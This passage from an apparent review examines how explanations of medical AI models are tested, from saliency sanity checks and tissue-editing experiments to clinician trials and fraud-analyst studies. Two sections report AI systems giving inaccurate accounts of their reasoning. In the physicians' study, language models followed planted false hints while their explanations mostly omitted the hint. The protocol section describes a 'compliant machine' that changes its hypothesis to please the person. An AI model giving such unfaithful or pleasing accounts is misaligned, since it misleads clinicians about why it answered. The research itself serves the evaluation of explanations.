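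Experiments on heatmaps provide an example of intuition going wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map which explains a network should change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their correct labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

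Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing almost the same maps even when the network's values were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a neural network. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people also pay attention to edges, so the maps looked sensible regardless of what the network had learned.

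Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a less clear result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, but many signs had changed, so the points counting for and against the label no longer matched the original map. The result matters for pathology because Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to this method in a common type of network, under certain conditions. A pathologist might see outlined cells on such a map even if the network had learned nothing about them.

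A method that fails these checks cannot show what a network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. A program that scattered red dots according to the network's values would also pass. The checks also test a method in general, so they cannot establish whether a particular reading of a particular map is true.

### Moving a window across bowel cancer tissue

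Schirris and colleagues put a particular explanation into words and then tested it. They require a good explanation to be criticisable, meaning that an experiment could count against it, and hard to vary, as Deutsch demands. It must also be non-authoritarian, so it should not matter whether a famous pathologist, a doctoral student or a computer proposed it.

The model was an open-source network that predicts how dangerous a patient's bowel cancer is. It divides a slide into patches about a quarter of a millimetre wide and combines them into one risk score, giving some patches more weight than others. Schirris and colleagues looked at its scores for single patches. They derived an explanation from the developers' analyses, that fast-growing or poorly differentiated tumour (tumour that no longer resembles normal tissue), tumour growing into fat, and an aggressive-looking border between the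 tumour and the connective tissue around it all raise the score. Better differentiated tissue and organised groups of immune cells should lower the score.

The team built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects. They looked for places where two kinds of tissue met and moved the patch across the border in overlapping steps.

| What entered the patch | Predicted change in score | Observed change |
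|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Fall | Rise; glands often received very high scores elsewhere too |
| Lymphocytes | Fall | Rise here, although many other areas with lymphocytes scored low |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Rise | Rise, from 6 to 11; other places gave highly consistent results |

The lymphocyte result refutes the claim that immune cells always lower the score, but not the claim that they usually do. The result for glands is easier to dispute, because pathologists normally use "well differentiated" to describe tumours. A defender could say that the explanation was never about healthy glands, but then it would leave the model's behaviour on healthy tissue unexplained. Schirris and colleagues expect the model to give healthy glands little weight when it scores a whole slide, but they warn that the glands could matter on slides with little tumour.

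In their workshop slides, Schirris and colleagues add healthy glands, followed by two question marks, to the features that raise the score. By Popper's rules, the amended explanation needs its own test.

Moving the patch brought in glands but also removed connective tissue, and the score may have risen because of that loss. A pathologist could check this by finding places where glands replace some other tissue, or where the amount of connective tissue stays the same.

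### Predicting the score from the explanation

Three well-chosen places cannot show how well an explanation works in general. Schirris and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images and text, to describe 132 patches from 15 slides. They then gave GPT-4o each description with an explanation of the risk model, and asked it to predict whether the score would be high, medium-high, medium-low or low. If the explanation is good, these predictions should match the risk model's scores.

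They measured the match with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Let s⁺ be the prediction for a randomly chosen patch that the risk model scored high, and s⁻ the prediction for one that it scored low. Then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the predictions tend to be the wrong way round. The team reduced GPT-4o's four answers to "high" or "low", so the AUROC is the average of the percentage of high patches it got right and the percentage of low patches it got right.

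Besides the detailed explanation, they tested a crude one (tumour raises the score and lymphocytes lower it), its reverse, and a nonsensical one about cows and camels. They also repeated the test on patches with more extreme scores, which should be easier to predict. The figures after ± show how much each result varied when they resampled the patches.

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 patches with clearer scores | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
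|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Crude, reversed | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| Crude | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Detailed | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

The test can tell a relevant explanation from its opposite, but it could not separate the crude explanation from the detailed one. About 21 of the 29 extreme patches had high scores and 8 had low ones, so getting one more patch right changes the AUROC by at least 0.02, and the two explanations differed by only that much. Even the explanation about cows and camels scored 0.60 on this subset. Reversing the predictions of the reversed explanation would give 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the same claim unreversed, so wording or chance made more difference than the extra detail.

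Schirris and colleagues suggest that sorting patches only into "high" and "low" may be too coarse to reveal the benefit of the detail. They may be right, but until a finer test shows one, there is little reason to call the detailed explanation hard to vary, because people could predict the scores about as well without the parts about fat and the tumour border.

A low AUROC would not have refuted the explanation either, because GPT-4o may have described the tissue wrongly. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only one risk model on a small set of hand-selected patches. Repeating the test with a newer model and more patches would be fairly easy, since nobody has to label the patches.

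A high AUROC would have a different weakness, because a false explanation can also achieve one. Schirris and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes cows from camels by whether the background is meadow or desert. On ordinary photographs, the false explanation "it recognises the animals" would predict almost every answer correctly. To expose it, someone has to choose a picture for which the two explanations predict different answers, such as a cow in a desert.

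### Removing and adding tissue

A collection of slides may not include suitable pictures, but researchers can make them. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues present HIPPO, a method that removes patches from a slide or adds patches from another one. It works on models that treat a slide as an unordered collection of patches, so removing one leaves no hole for the model to react to.

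They applied it to six models that look for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Pathologists had already outlined the tumours on the test slides, of which 49 contained cancer and 80 did not. If a model answers "cancer" because of the tumour, removing the tumour should change the answer to "no cancer", and adding tumour to a healthy slide should change it to "cancer".

One model had classified every original test slide correctly. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the tumours, it still classified 27% of the slides as cancer. This fell to 12% when they also removed about a millimetre of tissue around each tumour. The model may have been using real changes that a tumour causes in nearby tissue, or it may have learned a poor boundary between healthy and cancerous tissue. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

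The researchers also added one tumour patch, about an eighth of a millimetre wide, to each of the 80 healthy slides. The same model missed the cancer in 33 of them, while three of the other models missed none. The patch was the same each time, so these results are weak evidence about small tumours in general, but they do refute the claim that any amount of tumour is enough for this model to detect cancer.

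HIPPO also showed that an attention map can be misleading. The researchers put a blue square, resembling a mark from a pathologist's pen, on every slide without cancer and trained a new model. It classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention map highlighted the tumours. Yet removing the tumours did not change its answers, because they depended on whether the blue square was present. A pathologist who inspected the map would have had no reason to object to it.

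In another case, the attention map led to a correct hypothesis. A model had missed the cancer on one slide, and its attention was strongest on fat. A pathologist confirmed that the areas were fat, the researchers removed them, and the model then found the cancer. When they added the same fat to the other 48 slides with cancer, it caused the models to miss the cancer on only one to five slides, depending on the model. The fat explained this error well, but it would be a poor general explanation of the models' errors.

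Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also compared HIPPO with attention on models that predict survival. In 30 of 67 high-risk melanoma slides, the patches with the most attention lowered the predicted risk. HIPPO's search found patches that raised it every time, but the search has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses patches by their effect on the model's output.

Other researchers have used HIPPO to test a hypothesis that came from biology rather than from a map. Their paper, *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* (2026), describes models that predict a genetic risk score from images of tissue. The score is based on genes active in the tumour, so the researchers expected tumour tissue to be necessary and sufficient for a high-risk prediction. They located the tumours from pen marks on the slides. The experiments supported both expectations.

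### Changing one feature at a time

Removing a patch can show that it mattered, but not whether the model responded to the nuclei, the crowding of the cells or the colour of the stain. In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) generate pairs of artificial tissue images that are meant to differ in only one of these. Before they run the model under test, they measure whether the requested change has appeared. They also generate several versions of each image and keep the one that best matches the requested arrangement of cells. They choose it without looking at the tested model's answers, so they cannot favour images that give the result they want.

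The artificial images still differ from images of real tissue. On a common measure of the distance between two sets of images, the artificial and real sets scored 36.7, while two sets of real images scored 16.4. A model might therefore respond to some flaw in the artificial images. Innani and colleagues warn that edited images of tissue can break biological constraints, such as those on the shape of nuclei, and say that interpreting the images requires expert review.

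### Two standards from 2026

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a five-point checklist for papers on explainability. Under the checklist, a paper's main claim should be one that an experiment could refute. The paper should also test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim, and should not use a visualisation as validation. The other three points are a precise definition, a concrete use and an evaluation with people in the intended setting.

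Current practice falls well short of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, and twelve had used quantitative measures. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but practice in pathology is similar. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute, introduces a benchmark of six heatmap methods for whole slides and remarks that hardly anyone has investigated whether such heatmaps are valid.

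Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another, because the tests measure different things. A developer who says only that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" therefore leaves out the most important information, which is what the test predicted.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations could become a way of evaluating models if claims about a model's workings were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its hypothetical example, a translation program must choose a masculine or feminine word for "doctor" in Spanish, and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the program chooses the masculine word. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could be detecting either men or doctors. Both explanations fit those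 data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about a man who is not a doctor.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models do best on falsifiability. These models first predict concepts that domain experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then base their answer on them. A doctor can therefore change a concept and see whether the answer changes. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three standards. However, the claim that the highlighted areas drive a model's output is falsifiable, and the blue-squares experiment falsified it for one model.

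### What a pathologist can test alone

A pathologist could carry out most of a test without help, using a viewer like the one Schirris and colleagues built. She could choose the tissue, write down whether the score should rise or fall, move the patch and read the new score. Her knowledge of tissue would help her find counterexamples, such as places where lymphocytes gather without any tumour. She could also reject edited images that don't resemble real tissue. However, Schirris and colleagues ran their own experiments, so it remains to be shown that pathologists from outside the project could do the same.

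Some steps still need a method expert. The sanity checks require replacing the network's parameters or retraining it, and interpreting patch scores requires knowing how they affect the result for the whole slide. A pathologist might correctly find that healthy glands raise a patch's score without knowing that those patches barely affect the slide's result.

A good tool could also remove the same number of patches at random, to check that the model is not just reacting to the edit itself. If the model's answer changes just as often, the original result is little evidence that the model relied on the tissue the pathologist removed.

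### Right about the model and wrong about the disease

An explanation that passes these tests may describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the disease, because the tests compare it only with the model's output, and a perfect explanation would predict all the model's mistakes too. Schirris and colleagues, for example, checked predictions of the model's risk score, not of how long patients lived.

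In HIPPO's experiments on melanoma, adding immune cells from low-risk slides to high-risk ones lowered the average predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.25. This is good evidence that the model treats these cells as a favourable sign, as doctors already do. But the model was poor at predicting survival. It put pairs of patients in the right order only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

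Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also copied the immune cells already present on each high-risk slide, to imitate a treatment that multiplies a patient's own immune cells. With a hundred times as many immune cells, the predicted risk fell by about 21%. They say that this does not measure whether the treatment works, but can suggest which patients might benefit. Only a clinical trial could test that suggestion.

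Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* reports a 2026 study by Dawood and colleagues of models that predict molecular biomarkers, such as mutations, from tissue images. The models relied on correlations in the data, and their accuracy often declined where those correlations were absent. If a network predicts a mutation from a tissue pattern that usually occurs with it, removing the pattern would change the network's output, as a faithful explanation predicts. But the network would still be wrong about a patient who has the pattern without the mutation, and detecting that error would require a genetic test.

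## What happens when experts judge explanations

A laboratory can test an explanation by staining a slide, and a developer can test one by covering part of an image. Neither test requires anyone to judge whether the explanation looks right. In most studies with domain experts, researchers either ask for that judgment or show the experts an explanation and record what they then decide. The conclusions such a study can support depend on the experts' task and on whether the researchers knew beforehand which explanations were false.

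### Michie's demand for refutable decisions

The idea that people should be able to refute a machine's decisions goes back at least to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, retell his story about a chess program that Kenneth Thompson presented in 1977. The program defended the ending of king and rook against king and queen, using a table that held a move for every possible position. International Masters who played the queen's side should have won, but they found the defence bizarre and repeatedly failed. They wanted to know the program's strategy, but the only answer anyone could give was "It's in the table."

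This did not bother Michie much in chess, but it worried him in air traffic control and nuclear power, where supervisors have to decide whether a strange action is a malfunction. He wanted designers to ensure that a system's decisions are "not only scrutable but refutable". He later called a machine-learning system weak if it only improves its performance, strong if it also communicates what it has learned in a form people can understand, and ultra-strong if it teaches people to perform better themselves. Michie expected the communication to be symbolic, for example in rules. If the program runs on those same rules, the rules accurately describe how it makes decisions, whereas a heatmap is not guaranteed to be accurate.

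Srinivasan and colleagues apply Michie's demand to explanations. They say that to refute an explanation, an expert must at a minimum class it as incomplete or incorrect. This demand is weaker than Popper's because the expert does not have to propose a test.

### How the two-way intelligibility protocol works

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, turned these ideas into a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. A person and a program discuss one case, such as an X-ray. Every message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag, which the sender chooses by comparing the other side's last message with their own position:

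- RATIFY: the prediction and the explanation both agree with the sender's.
- REVISE: one of them disagrees, and the sender changes position.
- REFUTE: one of them disagrees, and the sender does not change position.
- REJECT: both disagree.

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the tags alone. Let T be the list of tags that one side sends during a session. The session is one-way intelligible for that side if

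T contains RATIFY or REVISE, and T does not contain REJECT

It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both sides.

Suppose a program labels an X-ray "pneumonia" and gives a shadow in the left lung as the reason. A radiologist also diagnoses pneumonia but sees the shadow in the right lung. Because she disagrees with the explanation, she sends REFUTE with her own diagnosis and reason. The program changes its explanation to the shadow in the right lung and sends REVISE. She now agrees with both the diagnosis and the explanation, so she sends RATIFY, and the program does the same. The tags each side sent make the session two-way intelligible.

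Nobody in this session established where the shadow was, and the tags would have been the same if the radiologist had confused left and right. Nobody found out what had led the program to its diagnosis, either. Baskar and colleagues discuss a "compliant machine", which changes its hypothesis to suit the person. Its sessions also count as two-way intelligible.

### Trials of the protocol with language models

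Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried the protocol with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. No radiologists were available, so a database of diagnoses and reports by human experts took their place. A second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. In the other task the model proposed ways to synthesise 20 small drug molecules, and two chemists replied, one with graduate-level training in chemistry and the other with doctoral-level training. A session could last ten messages, and neither side could send REJECT at the beginning.

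| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, with database | Molecules, graduate-level chemist | Molecules, doctoral-level chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way intelligible for the human side | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| One-way intelligible for the model | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side accepted the first answer outright | 4 | 12 | 7 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs. Each REFUTE message from the database included the correct diagnosis and report. In about 15 of the 20 sessions, the model changed its answer and the database then ratified it. The model could have achieved this by repeating what it had just received. Mestha and colleagues guarded against this to some extent by letting the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. They dropped that check with the chemists, and they acknowledge that a chemist's message could then count as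 "intelligible" to the model even if the model performed no better.

The chemists had 20 sessions each, and the less experienced one had two more intelligible sessions than the other. Mestha and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the model can propose very different syntheses for the same molecule. A difference this small is no evidence about expertise. Nobody carried out the syntheses as part of the trial, so it can't show whether the chemists' objections were right.

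### What a REFUTE tag records

A REFUTE tag records that the sender disagrees about one thing and has not changed position. In the X-ray trial, a computer assigned the tag by checking whether two labels were equal and asking a language model whether two reports were consistent. The resulting disagreement with an authority is a refutation only if somebody has evidence that the authority is right.

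An earlier set of judgements shows how hard the tag is to interpret. A senior radiologist assessed 30 explanations from a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The system's neural networks estimated the probability of findings such as fluid-filled or inflamed areas of lung, and a decision tree combined the estimates. Each explanation described the path through the tree in words.

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure about the prediction |
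|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In 2022, Srinivasan and colleagues counted the 13 incomplete or incorrect explanations as intelligible, reasoning that people can refute only what they understand, and drew no conclusion about the other 17. A year later, Baskar and colleagues applied their protocol to the same 30 cases and counted only those 17 as intelligible. Of the other 13, they tagged 11 REFUTE and 2 REJECT. They reasoned, sensibly, that if someone refutes a mathematical proof and leaves, you can't tell from the tag whether they found a mistake or couldn't follow the proof.

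The table also suggests that the radiologist was mostly judging the predictions rather than the explanations. He found the explanation sufficient in 17 of the 21 cases where he accepted the prediction, and in none of the other nine. In one case, the explanation for "not Covid" included a low probability of air-space opacification, meaning hazy areas where something other than air fills the lung. He objected that it omitted such an area in the right upper lobe. If he was right, the claim that the lung was clear is false, and another scan could confirm this. But the network had produced a low estimate and the tree had used it, so the explanation described the system correctly, and any error was in the network's estimate.

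The first radiologist may also have been wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a second radiologist rejected different explanations. When two experts disagree about the same explanation, they cannot both be right, and settling the question takes further evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a stricter kind of refutation that would help with this. The expert must supply a counterexample, such as a case that the explanation's reasoning would mislabel. If the explanation is "cancer, because the nuclei are irregular", a pathologist could produce healthy tissue with irregular nuclei. They also allow a cancer without irregular nuclei as a counterexample, but this is weaker because irregular nuclei could be one of several sufficient signs of cancer.

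The protocol of Baskar and colleagues allows for experiments by including an "oracle", which always gives the right label and can represent data obtained from the world at some cost. They prove that if one side has consulted the oracle and both sides end in agreement, both will have the right prediction, given certain assumptions about how they compare answers. But the oracle gives no reasons, so both sides could still agree on a false explanation.

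### Fraud analysts with real and meaningless explanations

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing what people do with and without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop. A model gave each purchase a risk score, and the analysts could approve the purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

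The researchers varied what the analysts saw, using 500 purchases for each version. Three versions added an explanation of the score by LIME or one of two similar methods, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each listed six features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if away from it. Two more versions were placebos, one listing features picked at random and the other listing plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

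Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost the shop $300, because fraud brings penalties and attracts more fraud. Declining an honest $100 purchase cost $80 of the $400 the customer would be worth over time.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase | Correct decisions |
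|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster. The explanations did not significantly improve their decisions, and two of the three methods slowed them down by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet the analysts were more confident with the real explanations than with the score alone. They noticed something was wrong with the placebos, rating the information much lower and feeling less sure of their decisions. But they did not refer more purchases to a senior colleague, and their decisions were about as good as before.

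These experts could therefore tell a sensible list from a senseless one. They were judging plausibility, and nobody asked them whether a list described what the model had used. The experiment tests whether explanations help analysts do their job, and a true explanation may not help an analyst who already knows what it contains. There were also only three analysts, who saw the versions in a fixed order with the placebos last. They may have learned to ignore the lists before they reached the placebos.

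An earlier study with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy. Half the purchases in its sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later study, and it treated all mistakes as equally costly. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a related experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for matching papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw passages highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people without them. These participants were not specialists, so the result is weak evidence of what specialists would have noticed.

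### Physicians' ratings and tests of faithfulness

Language models explain their answers in fluent sentences that physicians can easily read and rate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, collecting such ratings and testing whether the models' stated reasons were faithful.

Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The lay people saw little difference between the models and rated all of them favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

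Afolabi and colleagues tested faithfulness with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one test they added a false hint, such as "the correct answer is B". The models then chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. A faithful explanation of such an answer would mention the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's never did. A physician who saw only the explanation could have criticised its medical reasoning but could not have known that a hint had produced the answer. To find that out, she would have to ask the question again without the hint, which requires no knowledge of how language models work.

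Another test is harder to interpret. Each step of a model's reasoning quoted part of the question, and the researchers blanked out these parts one at a time. The answer changed only about one time in ten, which they take as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor's reasons would also fail this test. In the researchers' own example, a baby has recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual blood cells. Removing "recurrent bacterial infections" should not change the diagnosis, especially as the next sentence mentions his bacterial infections again.

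Afolabi and colleagues also write that removing a step improved answers more often than it harmed them. For ChatGPT, removing a step spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones. But only 8 of its 100 original answers were wrong, so more answers got worse than better, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The test with hints is much stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

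The ratings and the faithfulness tests used different questions, so the study cannot quite show that physicians give high ratings to unfaithful explanations. In addition, the physicians rated accuracy, consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm rather than faithfulness. A better study would have physicians rate a mix of explanations, some for answers that a hint had changed and some for answers that it had not.

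Developers often draw stronger conclusions from experts' ratings than the ratings support. Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, trained a model to describe its reasoning about chest X-rays step by step. Four physicians compared its reasoning with that of a general-purpose model on 210 samples and strongly preferred it. Zhu and colleagues say this confirms its "superior interpretability". Part of the model's training used reasoning that another language model, GPT-4.1, had written after receiving the correct answer, so the new model was learning to justify known conclusions. Training also rewarded it for including image coordinates in its reasoning. The reward penalised coordinates outside the image but did not depend on whether the others marked the right spot. The physicians were asked to judge whether each step matched the X-ray, and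 they were able to, but their preference is not evidence that the steps led the model to its answer.

### Planted wrong cues and explanations known to be false

Giving experts a bad model is the best way to find out whether they catch it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

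Every participant then saw predictions from an ordinary model and a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
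|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps seemed to reduce the harm by about two points, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The model had learned to predict age, and the maps correctly highlighted bones. A clinician who understood the maps had good reason to ignore the prediction, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

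The trial measured diagnoses, so it does not show where the clinicians went wrong. Some may not have looked at the heatmaps, some may not have understood the colours, and others may have noticed that the maps highlighted the bones but trusted the model anyway. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Repeating the trial with a sentence next to each map, such as "this model responds to the bones and hardly at all to the lungs", would be useful. If accuracy recovered, it would mean that the clinicians had the medical knowledge to reject such a hypothesis but needed it stated explicitly.

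Heatmaps have had disappointing results in other medical experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant. The review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight is a survey in which 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM heatmaps understandable and trustworthy. This does not contradict the neurosurgeons' results, because people can like an explanation that does not help them.

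Some experts object to explanations without being asked. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that several clinicians thought the variables in the AI's explanations were physiologically implausible. The explanations did not make clinicians significantly more likely to follow the AI's advice. Such comments cannot show whether the model, the explanation or the clinicians were wrong, but they could have started a test.

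The explanations in the Michigan trial accurately described a bad model. Researchers have less often given experts explanations that misdescribe the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did so in ten insulin-dosing cases. The team shuffled the contributions among the features listed in each explanation. Experts then checked that none of the false explanations fit a rare but plausible patient. The clinicians who chose the doses did not know that the explanations had been altered.

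This design can show whether a false explanation leads clinicians to a worse dose, and the team measured the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence. It does not measure whether clinicians noticed that the explanation was false, since they might recognise it as nonsense and still accept a good dose. The team also removed anything plausible, which left the false explanations that an expert is most likely to catch. A false explanation that fits medical knowledge would be a harder test.

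*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which physicians received safe and deliberately dangerous advice about the same patient, with identical explanations. Physicians could not have told from the explanation which advice to reject, however closely they studied it, so the experiment tests whether they rely on their own knowledge.

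A proper detection study could borrow features from two 2026 experiments, although neither was designed for domain experts. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants learned to predict how an AI would classify a curve, with the help of a heatmap. The researchers set the heatmap's overlap with the part of the curve that mattered at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers on 20 more. Predicting the model's output is a better task than rating an explanation, because a prediction can be wrong.

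People who can work out an answer themselves do not need the explanation, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave high school graduates science problems that were too hard for them. Studies of experts face the same difficulty. A radiologist who can see that the diagnosis is wrong will probably find fault with the explanation too, as the one who judged the Covid-19 system did. A detection study would therefore need to include both correct answers with false explanations and wrong answers with true ones. Experts who can recognise a false explanation should object only to the explanations in the first group.

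### Asthma, X-ray markers and skin

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case of experts catching a model's mistake. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Physicians knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care, where good treatment lowered their death rate.

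The physicians refuted the claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia, not the explanation of the model, which correctly described a rule that fit the records. They used that explanation to show that the model was unsafe. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home because of a low death rate that depended on keeping them in intensive care. The physicians needed to know about hospital practice but not about machine learning, since the rule was in plain words and was part of the model itself. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and nobody would have been able to see them.

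Networks that read X-rays have made comparable mistakes. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from several American hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, and a network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly. Heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right, which anyone who works with X-rays knows are not a sign of disease.

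Here too, experts could use the heatmap to reject the model, but the main evidence of a problem was that the networks often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. A network's ability to identify the hospital proves only that the image contains that information. To show that a pneumonia model relies on the marker, someone would have to remove the marker and run the model again.

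In 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues worked with physicians to systematically audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They generated counterfactual versions of skin images, and dermatologists described how these differed from the originals. Some differences were in the mole's pigment, which dermatologists also use. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which should not matter. Because an image may change in several ways at once, the claim that a classifier responds to colour balance is still a hypothesis, which developers can test by changing the colour balance alone.

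An older system, PEIRS, went further and let experts correct the model. It helped a pathologist interpret laboratory results about 30 years ago, and Srinivasan and colleagues call it the most direct example of refutation in medical computing. PEIRS consisted of rules and exceptions to them. When the pathologist disagreed with the rule behind an interpretation, the system gained a new rule and did not repeat the mistake. It was in routine use for about four years and accumulated some 2,000 rules. Like the physicians in the asthma case, the pathologist refuted claims about patients, and did not have to wonder whether an explanation matched the program, because the explanation was the rule the program had used.

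This arrangement also limited PEIRS. The system could not propose rules of its own, so the pathologist could never learn anything new from it. No rule could separate two patients who needed different interpretations but had identical descriptions in the system's vocabulary. Srinivasan and colleagues add that such a system depends on experts being right when they object, and that experts sometimes fail to correct a machine's errors.

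In all these cases, experts used an explanation to find fault with a model, and the explanation was either true of the model or supported by other evidence. No expert in these cases examined an explanation of a neural network and showed that it misdescribed the network.

### How often researchers ask anyone

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. They read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported such an evaluation.

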